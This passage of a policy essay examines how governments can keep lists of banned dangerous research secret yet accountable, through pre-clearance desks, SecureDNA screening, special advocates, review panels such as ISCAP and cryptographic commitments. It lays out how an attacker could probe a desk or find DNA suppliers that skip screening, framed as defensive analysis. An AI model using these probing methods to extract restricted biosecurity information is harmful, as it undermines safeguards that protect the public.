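The calculation treats leaks as independent and assumes that every leak reaches all five groups. The second assumption is pessimistic, because a remark to a colleague at a conference usually goes no further. But one resentful employee could post the whole notice online, and some people would feel entitled to do so if they thought the ban unjust.

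Tiered access is the natural remedy. Perhaps only the safety officer needs to see the entry, while everyone else learns which experiments to bring to her first. Confidentiality agreements and criminal penalties deter some leakers, but not spies. The enforcer can also reduce the temptation to leak by giving recipients a way to complain, so they can protest without publishing the notice.

### Advantages for insiders

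People who receive the details can plan around a ban, while their competitors have to guess what it covers. A laboratory that knows exactly which experiment is forbidden can do a closely related one without risking a violation. A rival that has read only the broad public rule may abandon the whole area.

Access can also be valuable. When Commerce partly reversed its order in June 2026, only the organisations it trusted could use Mythos 5. Around the same time OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, limited a new model to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

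Private letters also make it hard to tell whether officials treat rivals alike. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Commerce whether other companies' models had the same capability, whether it had tested them by the same standard and whether it had sent their developers similar letters. At a July hearing reported by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, said that such letters do not necessarily go through the multi-department review that licence applications do. He would neither confirm nor deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive had complained about the models beforehand, but said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks.

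Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected at the same hearing that officials were making major policy through private letters. The obvious alternative is a rule that applies to everyone. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a temporary control once it knows which technical features worry it, so that every developer would know the threshold. Just Security proposes public guidance on the threat, what a company must do about it and whether other models are likely to face restrictions. But Kessler told the committee he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

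Publishing the threshold is better when it reveals little, as would probably be true for a product that hundreds of millions of people have already used. When the threshold is dangerous to reveal, the enforcer can still publish who qualifies to see it and how to apply, and give the same details to everyone who qualifies. It should also set an end date for each private notice and require a new justification to extend it, preferably from someone other than the official who wrote the notice. The patent system already sets an end date, but the agency that wanted the secrecy also decides whether to extend it.

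## Answering whether a project is banned without revealing the list

An enforcer can't privately notify a scientist it has never heard of, but she can ask the enforcer's pre-clearance desk whether her project is banned before she starts it. The desk can give fair notice one project at a time, even if nobody outside the enforcer's office has read the list. But each refusal reveals part of the list, and enough refusals could reveal all of it.

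### What the desk receives and what it promises

A virologist planning a two-year study would send the desk roughly what she would send a careful funder: her research question, the organisms and techniques, the people and laboratories involved, and the results she expects, including any she doesn't want. A one-line question about bat viruses wouldn't be enough, because the desk couldn't tell which experiments it was approving.

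The desk can approve the project, approve it with changes, refuse it or ask for more detail. It doesn't have to give reasons, but it should attach the project description it relied on to its answer, so that nobody can later dispute what it approved.

The answer is most useful to a researcher if it binds the enforcer. Nobody can then punish her for doing what she described, even if inspectors later decide the answer was wrong. She loses this protection if she lied, left out something important or ran a different experiment. American taxpayers can already get similar rulings from the Internal Revenue Service, which normally has to honour a ruling if the taxpayer described the transaction accurately.

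A tax office can let its mistakes stand, but an enforcer must be able to stop an approved experiment if it learns that the experiment could start an epidemic. The general power to halt research, with compensation for lost work, lets it do so without punishing anyone for what the desk approved.

An answer that doesn't bind the enforcer may leave the virologist worse off than if she had never asked, because officials now have a signed description of her plans.

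### The Russian hypersonics cases

Russian research institutes have a procedure much like pre-clearance. Before a scientist goes to a conference, the institute's security office, known as the first department, certifies that his material contains no state secrets. This has done little to protect physicists who study hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound), according to *We Will Imprison This One and Buy That One*, an article by the Russian investigative outlet IStories.

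On 5 May 2026 a court in Novosibirsk sentenced two of these physicists, Valery Zvegintsev, 82, and Vladislav Galkin, 71, to 12 and a half years each for treason. Both had pleaded not guilty. Supporters said the security services had cleared their publications and foreign travel in advance, according to Reuters' *Two more Russian hypersonic scientists are convicted of treason*. The case against Zvegintsev reportedly began with an article on the physics of gases in an Iranian journal. A source at the Russian Academy of Sciences told journalists that two expert reviews had checked the article for classified information, according to Meduza's *Open letter reveals fourth Novosibirsk scientist hit with treason charges* (2023).

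An appeal court began hearing the case behind closed doors on 29 October 2026. It adjourned almost at once so that doctors could examine Galkin, whose relatives say he has an illness that legally rules out prison, according to Kommersant's *Медэкспертиза назначена осужденному за госизмену сибирскому физику* (2026). The trial court had left both men under house arrest until their sentences took effect.

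*The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* (2026), published by T-invariant, which covers Russian science, counts 11 physicists in the hypersonics cases since 2015, three of whom have died. The total depends on whom one includes, and this one includes a laser physicist whose recent papers had nothing to do with hypersonics. Two of Zvegintsev's colleagues at his institute, Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, received prison sentences of 14 and 15 years in 2024. Arrests of scientists in other fields have also continued, and The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026) reported another in July.

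According to IStories, investigators get round a certificate by pressing the people who signed it to say that they hadn't studied the material, or that the scientist had talked them into signing. The investigators then commission a new review from experts they choose themselves, usually military engineers, who may classify even information from textbooks. In a 2023 open letter, Zvegintsev's colleagues wrote that reviewers had scrupulously checked the work for restricted information. The colleagues asked of the investigators' experts, "What is their professional level?", as quoted in The Moscow Times' *3 Russian Hypersonic Missile Scientists Jailed for Treason, Colleagues Say* (2025).

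Nearly all of this comes from colleagues, human rights lawyers and journalists critical of the government. The trials were closed, so outsiders can't rule out that prosecutors had evidence about something other than the cleared papers. But the procedure has a weakness whether or not the men are guilty. An institute gave the clearance, and nothing obliged the FSB, which brought the case, to accept the institute's opinion.

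The scientists who remained had no way of knowing what was safe. Their funders judged them by their publications, but the scientists wrote in the letter that "any paper or presentation can lead to high treason charges". A group of young researchers from Novosibirsk met with the regional FSB to ask what the limits were. According to T-invariant, the answer was roughly, "Just work well and don't do anything bad." A source at the institute knew three young colleagues who had left after the arrests, and thought there were probably far more.

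Olga Orlova, T-invariant's editor, told IStories that the FSB's method works because it is unpredictable, since scientists who understood the rules could adapt to them. She is guessing at the FSB's motives. But an enforcer that wants scientists to avoid a few dangerous experiments and carry on with everything else needs them to understand the rules and adapt.

IStories also reports that Russia's science ministry has been pushing for a law requiring institutes to get the FSB's approval for international projects. Institutes would then at least be asking the agency that makes the arrests. But the law would protect scientists only if it also barred the FSB from prosecuting work it had approved, even if it later found an expert who disagreed with the approval.

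### How much an answer reveals

Information theorists measure answers in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question conveys one bit if the person asking thought both answers equally likely, and less on average if she already had a good idea. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that her project is banned can expect to learn

$$-0.05\log_2 0.05 - 0.95\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits.}$$

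The two answers behind this average reveal very different amounts. If the desk approves her project, she learns only 0.07 bits, because she expected approval. If it refuses, she learns 4.3 bits. The desk can therefore tell people fairly freely that their projects are allowed, at least until it has approved so many that people can spot what is missing.

Declining to answer can reveal as much as a refusal. If a desk approves every lawful project and answers "no comment" to the rest, applicants will soon work out that "no comment" means the project is banned.

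The US Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons, forbids people with access to nuclear secrets from commenting on whether published material is classified or accurate. If they corrected false claims and kept quiet about true ones, readers could work out which were true. The same problem arose when the government asked a judge to stop *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article about the hydrogen bomb. The government had to argue that the article contained real secrets, which suggested to everyone else that much of it was correct.

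Intelligence agencies use a similar reply, called a Glomar response. It is named after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist later asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any. The reply protects a secret only if the agency also gives it when it has no records to hide.

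A pre-clearance desk has to tell applicants whether their project is banned, because they need to know whether to start work. It can give everyone else a Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies. A journalist who asks whether a topic is on the list, or a scientist who asks whether the desk turned down her rival, should get the same reply whatever the truth is.

### Forty years or two

An attacker who knows a field well could write down 200 research directions that might be on the list, then pose as an honest scientist to ask about them. If the desk lets each person ask five questions a year, he needs 200 ÷ 5 = 40 years to test every candidate. With nineteen accomplices, he can ask 100 questions a year and finish in two years.

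He may not need to test them all. If only one of the 200 is banned and he asks about them in random order, he will find it on average about halfway through, after roughly twenty years alone or one year with his accomplices. He will be quicker if he is good at guessing which directions worry the enforcer.

He would be quicker if the desk let him combine questions. He could ask whether a project that used any of 100 of the 200 directions would be allowed, then keep halving whichever group contained the entry. Eight questions are enough to find one entry among 200, because 2⁸ is 256. Even working alone, he would finish in the second year.

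The desk can prevent this by requiring full proposals, refusing hypothetical questions, and sending back any proposal that covers several separate projects. Full proposals are also slow to write. At three weeks each, 200 would take one person more than eleven years. Language models can now do much of the drafting, so the desk should pay more attention to what they can't supply, such as a real laboratory and a head of department willing to sign.

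A limit of five questions per person works only if the system verifies identities, since otherwise one person can register under twenty names. A limit for each institution also helps. If the attacker and his accomplices all work at one university, and the university may ask 25 questions a year, they need eight years instead of two. But a large university with many virologists might use up its 25 questions on legitimate projects by March.

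Refusals reveal the most about the list, so the desk could allow plenty of questions but look closely at anyone it has refused twice. An honest scientist would rarely be refused twice, whereas someone working through a list of suspicious topics would be fairly soon. The desk should also compare applications from different people, because if twenty seemingly unconnected applicants cover a field without overlapping, they are probably working together.

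If approvals arrive within a week and refusals take three months, an applicant who has heard nothing by the second week will know the project was refused. The desk can avoid this by answering every application after the same delay.

The desk can also use the same refusal letter for several kinds of refusal. If 10 proposals in a thousand match a secret entry and the desk refuses another 40 because the laboratory isn't safe enough, someone who gets the letter can infer only a 20% chance that her proposal matched an entry. Using the same letter doesn't block any more harmless work, because the desk would have refused those 40 projects anyway. However, those applicants won't learn that they only needed a safer laboratory. If the desk tells them, the other ten can infer from getting no explanation that their proposals matched secret entries.

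None of these measures protects the list from a state that can place twenty scientists in twenty real laboratories and wait. They work best against small groups, which have few real laboratories to apply from and would struggle to keep twenty people quiet for two years.

### Looking something up in a list nobody can read

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem, but they need to know within seconds whether a customer's order contains part of a dangerous virus. Customers don't want strangers to read their sequences, which may be trade secrets, and biosecurity specialists don't want to give every company a database of the world's most dangerous sequences.

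Carsten Baum, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues described SecureDNA, a free screening system, in 2024. It uses cryptography to check stretches of DNA as short as 30 letters without revealing the database to the company or the order to the people who run the system.

The method relies on a secret number, the key *k*, which the system's designers split between several servers so that no server holds all of it. To build the database, the designers turn each hazardous sequence *h* into a number $H(h)$ and raise that number to the power *k*. The database contains only the results, which nobody can turn back into DNA.

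To check a sequence *x*, the customer (usually the DNA company's own computer) has to compute $H(x)^k$ without knowing *k* or showing *x* to the servers. Here are the steps with two servers and small numbers. The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The key *k* is 7, and it is split so that one server holds 3 and the other holds 4.

| Step | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer turns the sequence into a number | $H(x)$ | 4 |
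| Customer blinds it with a random number, *r* = 5 | $B = H(x)^r$ | 4⁵ → 12 |
| One server applies its share, 3 | $B^{k_1}$ | 12³ → 3 |
| The other server applies its share, 4 | $B^{k_2}$ | 12⁴ → 13 |
| Customer multiplies the two replies | $B^{k_1+k_2} = H(x)^{rk}$ | 3 × 13 → 16 |
| Customer removes the blinding with *s* = 9 | $(H(x)^{rk})^s = H(x)^k$ | 16⁹ → 8 |

The number *s* undoes *r* because powers repeat every 11 steps in this example, and 5 × 9 = 45 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Raising 4 directly to the power 7 also gives 8, so the customer has the right answer without learning the key. If the database contains an 8, the sequence is on the list. A real system uses numbers dozens of digits long, so nobody can recover the key by trial and error.

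| Party | What it sees | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| A server with a share of the key | The blinded number *B* | That somebody asked something, but not what |
| The customer | $H(x)^k$ and whether it matches | Whether this one sequence is on the list |
| Whoever keeps the database | $H(x)^k$, if the customer sends it for comparison | Whether there was a match, but not the sequence if there wasn't |
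| A thief who steals the database | Scrambled numbers | Roughly how long the list is |

If a thief also got the whole key, he could scramble every known virus himself and see which ones matched, so the servers should belong to organisations that are unlikely to collude or be burgled by the same person.

The cryptography hides the list and the question, but customers still see the answer, so they can learn which sequences are on the list by checking them one at a time. SecureDNA's operators therefore need to apply the same limits as a pre-clearance desk.

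### Why research proposals are harder

There are 4³⁰, or about a billion billion, possible stretches of DNA 30 letters long. Someone who tested a million every second would need around 36,000 years to try them all. They would do better to test viruses that scientists have already sequenced, and could find out quite quickly which of those are on the list. But they would have little chance of discovering a hazard they couldn't already name.

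Research directions are much easier to guess because there are so few of them. The attacker with 200 candidates could run them all through an unlimited lookup in less than a second. In the imaginary country of dyers, where there were 100,000 combinations of dye and treatment, someone who tried a thousand combinations a second would find the forbidden experiment within 100 seconds. For a list of research directions, almost all of the protection would have to come from the limit on questions rather than from the cryptography.

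The method also needs an exact match, because two sequences that differ by one letter have unrelated scrambled versions. SecureDNA deals with this by adding likely variants of each hazard to the database. No one could do the same for research proposals, because scientists can describe the same experiment in different words, or describe a harmless one in words that sound alarming. An enforcer could make applicants choose from fixed menus of organisms, techniques and aims, but then there would again be few enough combinations for an attacker to guess.

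Somebody has to read and interpret each proposal, so a pre-clearance desk depends on a few trustworthy people who know both the list and the field. This carries the same risks of leaks as private notice. Cryptographic lookup could still do part of the job, such as checking a genetic sequence attached to a proposal, while staff read the plan itself.

### Screening DNA by what it does

American rules for screening DNA orders have also been moving away from exact comparison. A 2024 federal framework required companies to look for stretches of 200 DNA letters that matched a listed organism or toxin better than anything else, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's website on the rules. Health officials had already acknowledged the limits of such lists in guidance announced in the Federal Register (2023), which introduced the term "sequences of concern" for DNA that may contribute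 to disease or harm when placed in a new genetic setting.

The framework set the change for 13 October 2026. From then on, companies would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list, Ram (2026) wrote on the legal news site Law360. The government had promised that before the deadline it would publish guidance on how to do this, but Ram reported on 2 October that the guidance had not appeared.

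The deadline's importance was already doubtful because the executive order of May 2025 had told officials to replace the whole framework. They did so on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, summarises the new policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, will write the screening standards and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027. When NTI published its summary in mid-November, NIST still had to do this work, so the date for companies to screen by function had passed without a settled definition of function.

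Even with more time, the definition would be hard to write. *Beyond Sequence Similarity* (Able, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) argues for screening by function but lists standard definitions of dangerous functions among the problems researchers still have to solve. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the new policy real progress but said it was uncertain whether NIST would get the funds for the job, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article based on a report in *Science*.

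A protected database also makes it harder to screen by function. SecureDNA can find a variant that its designers predicted, but not a new protein that does the same damage with an unforeseen sequence. To recognise that protein, software has to analyse the sequence itself. Cryptographers can in principle run such an analysis on encrypted data, but it takes far more computing than looking up a number.

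According to the Johns Hopkins center, officials planned to consider three things when deciding which sequences to add under the 2024 framework: the evidence that a sequence causes harm, how easily somebody could misuse it, and how likely people were to recognise it as a candidate for misuse because its function was widely known. Favouring well-known hazards makes sense for a published list, but much less for a protected database. Officials most need to keep quiet about obscure hazards, and a protected database would let them screen for these without revealing them. If NIST keeps the same criteria, it should apply the last one only to any part of the list it publishes.

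### Which supplier to try

When a DNA company refuses an order, the customer learns something about what is restricted, just as a scientist does when a pre-clearance desk refuses her project. The new American policy makes it risky to collect such refusals. Companies must verify their customers' identities and keep records for at least eight years, and NTI reports that approved screening services will send flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A pre-clearance desk couldn't do the same without frightening off honest scientists, who come to it because they aren't sure whether their projects are allowed. DNA companies don't have this problem because customers don't normally order part of a dangerous virus to find out whether they may.

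Attackers can also look for a company that doesn't check. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen their orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants "strategic ambiguity", meaning that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

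Ambiguity about which suppliers screen orders lowers an attacker's chance of success. As a rough illustration, if 80% of suppliers screen and each of those catches a dangerous order 90% of the time, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 28% chance of success. If he can find out which suppliers don't screen, his chance rises to 100%.

The new policy may make it easier to find out which suppliers don't screen their orders. Scientists with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, so they need a list of them, and an attacker could use the same list to see which companies are missing. Some of those companies may screen anyway, though the policy doesn't require it, so an attacker couldn't be sure that an unlisted company doesn't. NTI wants Congress to make every supplier screen its orders, whoever the customer is. An attacker would then have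 no supplier that skips screening to find, at least in the United States, and the government could publish the list of certified companies without much worry.

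## Checking an enforcer whose list the public cannot read

Scientists can learn from private notice and pre-clearance what they may not do, but not whether the enforcer was right to ban it. If inspectors stop a scientist's work, she needs someone independent to judge her case. Someone also needs to check the whole list on the public's behalf, including the entries nobody disputes.

### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

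In February 1979 Howard Morland finished his article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent the Department of Energy a copy to check for accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

The government did not need to show that Morland had stolen anything. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defined "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material for energy, unless officials had declassified it. Such information is "born secret", meaning it is secret as soon as somebody thinks of it, even if no official has seen it. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, the government argued that this applied even to Morland's original work.

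Congress had in effect published a broad category and withheld the details. Anyone could read the definition, but a writer working from library books could not tell which of his conclusions officials would try to suppress. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* called the provision "astonishingly broad and vague and sweeping", but Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin held in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) that it was neither vague nor too broad.

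The government submitted some of its evidence in secret, so Morland and his editors could not read everything Warren read. The physicist Hans Bethe testified for the government that the article described ideas missing from the public literature. But witnesses for the magazine thought many competent scientists could work those ideas out from public sources, according to *The United States vs. The Progressive*.

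Warren concluded that some of the ideas were not public. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building such a bomb takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He banned it mainly because of what he called the "disparity of risk", meaning that somebody could later correct a mistaken ban, while mistakenly allowing publication could lead to nuclear annihilation. He issued an injunction against publication on 26 March.

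An enforcer could use this argument to defend almost any secret entry, because if the imagined catastrophe is bad enough, comparing the two mistakes favours secrecy even when the catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Warren looked for evidence that publication would make a difference, but he had to rely on affidavits from experts who disagreed. He decided against appointing independent experts because he expected them to disagree too. He offered the two sides mediation by a panel with security clearance, made up of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, but they did not agree to it before his deadline that afternoon.

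The government had not kept the secret as well as it claimed. Officials had declassified two weapons reports by mistake and left them on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. The government admitted that one of them contained the ideas it was trying to protect. Warren kept the injunction anyway in June, in a second ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. He held that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and said he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. His ruling may be legally sound, but if agents had read the reports, the injunction was keeping the secret mainly from Americans.

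The government dropped the case after the information appeared elsewhere, according to EBSCO, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. *The H-Bomb Case* puts the length of the ban at six months and nineteen days. The magazine had wanted the courts to decide whether the ban was lawful, but no higher court did.

### Arguing for someone who cannot see the evidence

Britain has tried to make the use of secret evidence fairer by appointing special advocates. After the attacks of September 2001, it detained foreigners whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport because their own countries might torture them. They could appeal to a special commission of judges, who saw all the evidence, but the detainees and their lawyers saw only the part the government considered safe to disclose. A law officer therefore appointed a special advocate for each detainee. The advocate could read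 the secret evidence, question witnesses about it and argue for disclosing more of it. After reading it, the advocate could not speak to the detainee again without the judges' permission.

Eleven of the detainees complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the judges held that a special advocate is of little use unless the detainee knows enough about the allegations to instruct the advocate. Lawyers call this minimum the gist of the case. Two of the men had left Britain before they could challenge their detention, and the judges compared what the government had told the other nine.

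| Detainees | What the government told them | Could they answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Detailed claims, such as meetings with named suspects at stated places and dates | Yes |
| Two | Evidence that they had raised or moved money, but not the evidence linking it to terrorism | No |
| Two | That they belonged to named extremist groups | No |

A man accused of attending a training camp on particular dates can offer an alibi without learning who informed on him. He couldn't do this if he were accused only of belonging to a group, because he would have nothing specific to deny.

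Later that year the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule to control orders, which restricted what terrorism suspects could do. The special advocates in those cases said they could show that evidence was unreliable or inconsistent and suggest innocent explanations, but could not supply an explanation that only the suspect knew.

Lord Phillips, the senior judge, thought the secret evidence in some cases would be so strong that nothing the suspect said could matter. He still supported the rule, partly because a judge can't always tell which cases those are, and partly because people resent a punishment that nobody will explain. Lord Hoffmann followed the European judges "with very considerable regret". He thought their decision was wrong and might have destroyed the control order system. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* records that the government gave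 up the orders in at least two cases because of the ruling.

### When the gist is the secret

In the terrorism cases, the government had a strong interest in hiding its sources. An enforcer that bans research wants to hide the hazard itself, so it may be unable to reveal the gist.

However, a scientist already knows what she was doing. In the imaginary country of dyers, inspectors could tell a dyer that they had stopped her because of the yeast in her recipe, without mentioning their worry that it could make a stain that spreads in the wash. She could reply that she had given up yeast a month earlier, or that they had confused her with a neighbour. But she couldn't reply that her unusual yeast never makes a spreading stain, because she wouldn't know about that worry.

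A special advocate who knew chemistry could make that argument for her, but only if he knew about her yeast. He should therefore ask her about everything unusual in her work before he reads the entry, since he may not be able to speak to her afterwards. These questions would help most when the scientist can guess roughly what matters, and least when nobody in her field has thought of the hazard.

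If the advocate can't do enough, the enforcer can explain the hazard to the scientist in confidence. She was already working close to it, so she may not learn much. If even that is too dangerous, the enforcer should drop the punishment, as the British government did. It can still stop the experiment and pay compensation. The European judges demanded nearly the same safeguards as in a criminal trial because the men faced long detention, and Lord Phillips spoke of people who risked penalties as severe as a control order. Stopping an experiment and compensating the scientist might therefore require less disclosure, although neither court decided this.

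### Reading the whole list

Most entries would never come before a judge. A scientist who gets a warning and changes her topic has no reason to sue, and one who loses a grant may not know that a secret entry was the cause. So somebody has to review the list without waiting for a complaint.

A reviewer needs more than access to the secret material. In an earlier British case, *Chahal*, a senior judge chaired an advisory panel that saw all the secret evidence against a man the government wanted to deport. The European judges did not accept the panel as a substitute for a court. The man had no right to a lawyer before it and got only an outline of the case against him. The panel's advice was also secret, and the government could ignore it.

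The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) in the United States has much more power. Anyone can ask a federal agency to declassify a particular document, and can appeal to ISCAP if the agency refuses or takes too long. Its members are senior officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the National Security Advisor's staff and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, according to the National Archives' *NARA and Declassification*. They decide by majority, and only the President can overrule them.

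The panel has often found that agencies kept too much secret. The figures for 2002 come from ISCAP's *Federal Panel Releases Communiqué For 2002* (2003), and those for 2018 and 2019 come from an ISCAP presentation (2019). The others come from *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) and *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), both on Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog. The Archive is a private research group that campaigns against excessive secrecy.

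| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Secrecy upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2015 | over 2,400 | about 29% | about 46% | about 25% |
| 2002 alone | 101 | 11% | 55% | 34% |
| 2017 | not stated | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |

In every period, the panel released something from more than half of the documents. This is good evidence that agencies keep some secrets for too long, but it doesn't show that more than half of all American secrets are unnecessary, or how many entries on a list of current hazards would be mistakes. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that a small group of researchers files most of the appeals, and they presumably choose cases they expect to win. Many of the documents are decades old, and a partial release may be only a few sentences.

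The panel is also slow. It had 221 appeals waiting in 2010 and 1,286 in 2019. In the 2023 fiscal year it decided 18 and closed another 29 without a decision, according to the *Report for Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which runs the panel's daily work. At 18 a year, the panel would need about 67 years to decide the 1,200 or so that remained.

In August 2026 ISOO announced reforms in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions*. More than half of the pending appeals reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline, and the panel can now vote to send those back to the agency. It will also look for rulings that settle many appeals at once. ISOO's staff will make agencies confirm that they have changed their rules to follow the panel's decisions. This check could matter more than speed, because Unredacted complained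 in 2017 that the panel's decisions had little effect on some agencies' habits.

A panel for banned research would have far less to read. If the list had 60 entries, members could review all of them every year, since ISCAP reviewed 88 documents even in 2019. ISCAP can wait for a historian to ask about a particular document, but this panel would have to work through the list unprompted, because people outside the enforcer couldn't ask about entries they didn't know existed.

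### Expiry dates and published counts

An expiry date forces an enforcer to review an old entry. American agencies write classification guides, which set out what their staff must keep secret, why and until when. These are probably the closest thing in American government to a secret list of bans. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) examined 38 of them in the 2023 fiscal year and found that 70% broke at least one requirement. Seven did not properly specify when the secrecy would end, and five left out the reasons for some or all of it. The next year, eight of the nine guides it examined fell short of the requirements, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

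Some guides also let officials exempt documents from automatic declassification after 25 years, even though the agency had no authority to do so. An expiry date is therefore useful only if someone outside the agency controls the extensions. ISOO's *Appeal Procedures for the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel* (2026) explains that ISCAP has this power over exemptions from automatic declassification. Patent secrecy orders have no such check, and agencies renew nearly all of them.

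An enforcer can't simply copy automatic declassification, because a biological hazard may be as dangerous after 25 years as it was when it was listed. When an entry expires, it should go to the review panel instead of the public. The ban ends unless the panel votes to renew it.

The public can learn a good deal from numbers without reading any entries. An enforcer could report that its list had 60 entries, that it had added four and removed two, and that it had stopped nine projects, three of which the panel later allowed to continue. The 2026 American policy on dangerous biology requires the government's new review board to report publicly each year on its recommendations. The board must leave out information that could compromise national security, laboratory security, trade secrets or personal privacy. It must also name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.

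This is a useful start, but the board will be reporting on its own work, and the policy does not specify which figures it must publish. American experience suggests that the policy should. ISOO's annual report shrank from 69 pages to 12 for the 2018 fiscal year, and Unredacted reported that it no longer included figures on how often ISCAP had overruled agencies. The panel presented those figures separately in November 2019.

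Even honest agencies can report unreliable figures. Agencies told ISOO they had spent $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, $714 million in 2022 and just under $300 million in 2023. ISOO thought they had probably counted differently each year rather than cut spending so fast. Whoever sets up an enforcer should decide in advance what it must count and how.

Publishing the number of entries on the list can also reveal what they are. If an enforcer reports a new entry in virology a month after a virology conference, readers will search the talks for it. Annual totals for all fields together would reveal much less.

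### A fingerprint of the list

Suppose a laboratory embarrasses a minister. Inspectors close it, and officials then add an entry covering its work to the secret list and backdate the entry to last year. A panel that reads the list a month later may see nothing wrong. In Alexander Nikitin's case, the judges could see that one of the secret decrees was newer than his work, but a less scrupulous ministry could have changed the date.

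An enforcer can rule out this kind of backdating with a cryptographic commitment. The enforcer uses a public formula to turn the secret list into a short number, called a fingerprint, and publishes only that number. Nobody can work out the list from the fingerprint, and the enforcer can't find a different list with the same fingerprint. A judge or panel that later reads the list can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the published one to see whether the list has changed.

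In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed that authorities use cryptographic commitments to prove that they had fixed their decision rules in advance, without publishing the rules. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and colleagues designed a system that used commitments to make secret surveillance orders from American courts more accountable.

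For example, suppose an enforcer numbers all the research directions it might ban, and its list contains 17, 42 and 88. It starts with a secret random number, 412. For each entry, it adds the entry's number to the running result, squares the sum and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997.

| Entry | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | (412 + 17)² = 184,041 | 593 |
| 42 | (593 + 42)² = 403,225 | 437 |
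| 88 | (437 + 88)² = 275,625 | 453 |

The enforcer publishes 453 in January. In June it secretly adds entry 63. The next step is (453 + 63)² = 266,256, which leaves a remainder of 57. When the panel checks the list in July, it gets 57 instead of 453 and knows somebody has changed it. If officials had replaced entry 42 with 43 instead, the panel would have got 321.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, an attacker with 200 candidate directions could use a computer to calculate the fingerprints of all 1,313,400 possible lists of three in seconds. The numbers in the example are so small that the attacker could also try every possible random number, and the enforcer could easily find another list that gives 453. Real systems prevent both by using far larger numbers.

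The enforcer could also publish a separate fingerprint for each entry. It could then show a scientist the one entry that covers her project and prove that the entry was on the list before she started, without revealing any others. But outsiders could count the entries and see when each was added. To hide this, the enforcer could publish on fixed dates and include some fingerprints of blank entries.

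A fingerprint can't show that an entry is justified. If an official bans a line of research to protect a friend's company, the fingerprint proves only that he did so before January. He could also write an entry vague enough to cover whatever he wants to stop in June, or list hundreds of harmless directions in case one becomes inconvenient. And unless somebody matches every closed laboratory and refused grant to an entry, the enforcer could act against work that isn't on the list. Commitments make a review panel's job easier, but the panel still needs members who read the entries and can strike them out.

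### Do reviewers come to think like the enforcer?

Critics of secret review can object that the members of such a panel will gradually adopt the enforcer's outlook. Members need security clearance to read the list, which excludes many of the people most likely to object. They hear regularly from specialists in catastrophe but rarely from doctoral students who have lost their projects. Warren's "disparity of risk" would also influence every vote, because members would be publicly blamed if they struck out an entry and an epidemic followed, but hardly anyone would find out if they kept a pointless one.

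ISCAP's record is the best evidence that access to secrets doesn't make people approve of all secrecy. Its members are all federal officials, and several come from departments that produce many secrets, but they have overruled agencies in most of the cases they decided. It may help that each member usually judges other departments' secrets, and so has less reason to defend the original decision.

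But this reply is weaker for a list of current hazards. The panel's releases in 2023 included a 1969 study of American policy towards Korea, and releasing a document like that is unlikely to cause a disaster. The American board that reviewed the bird flu papers did deal with a current hazard, and it reversed itself in favour of publication.

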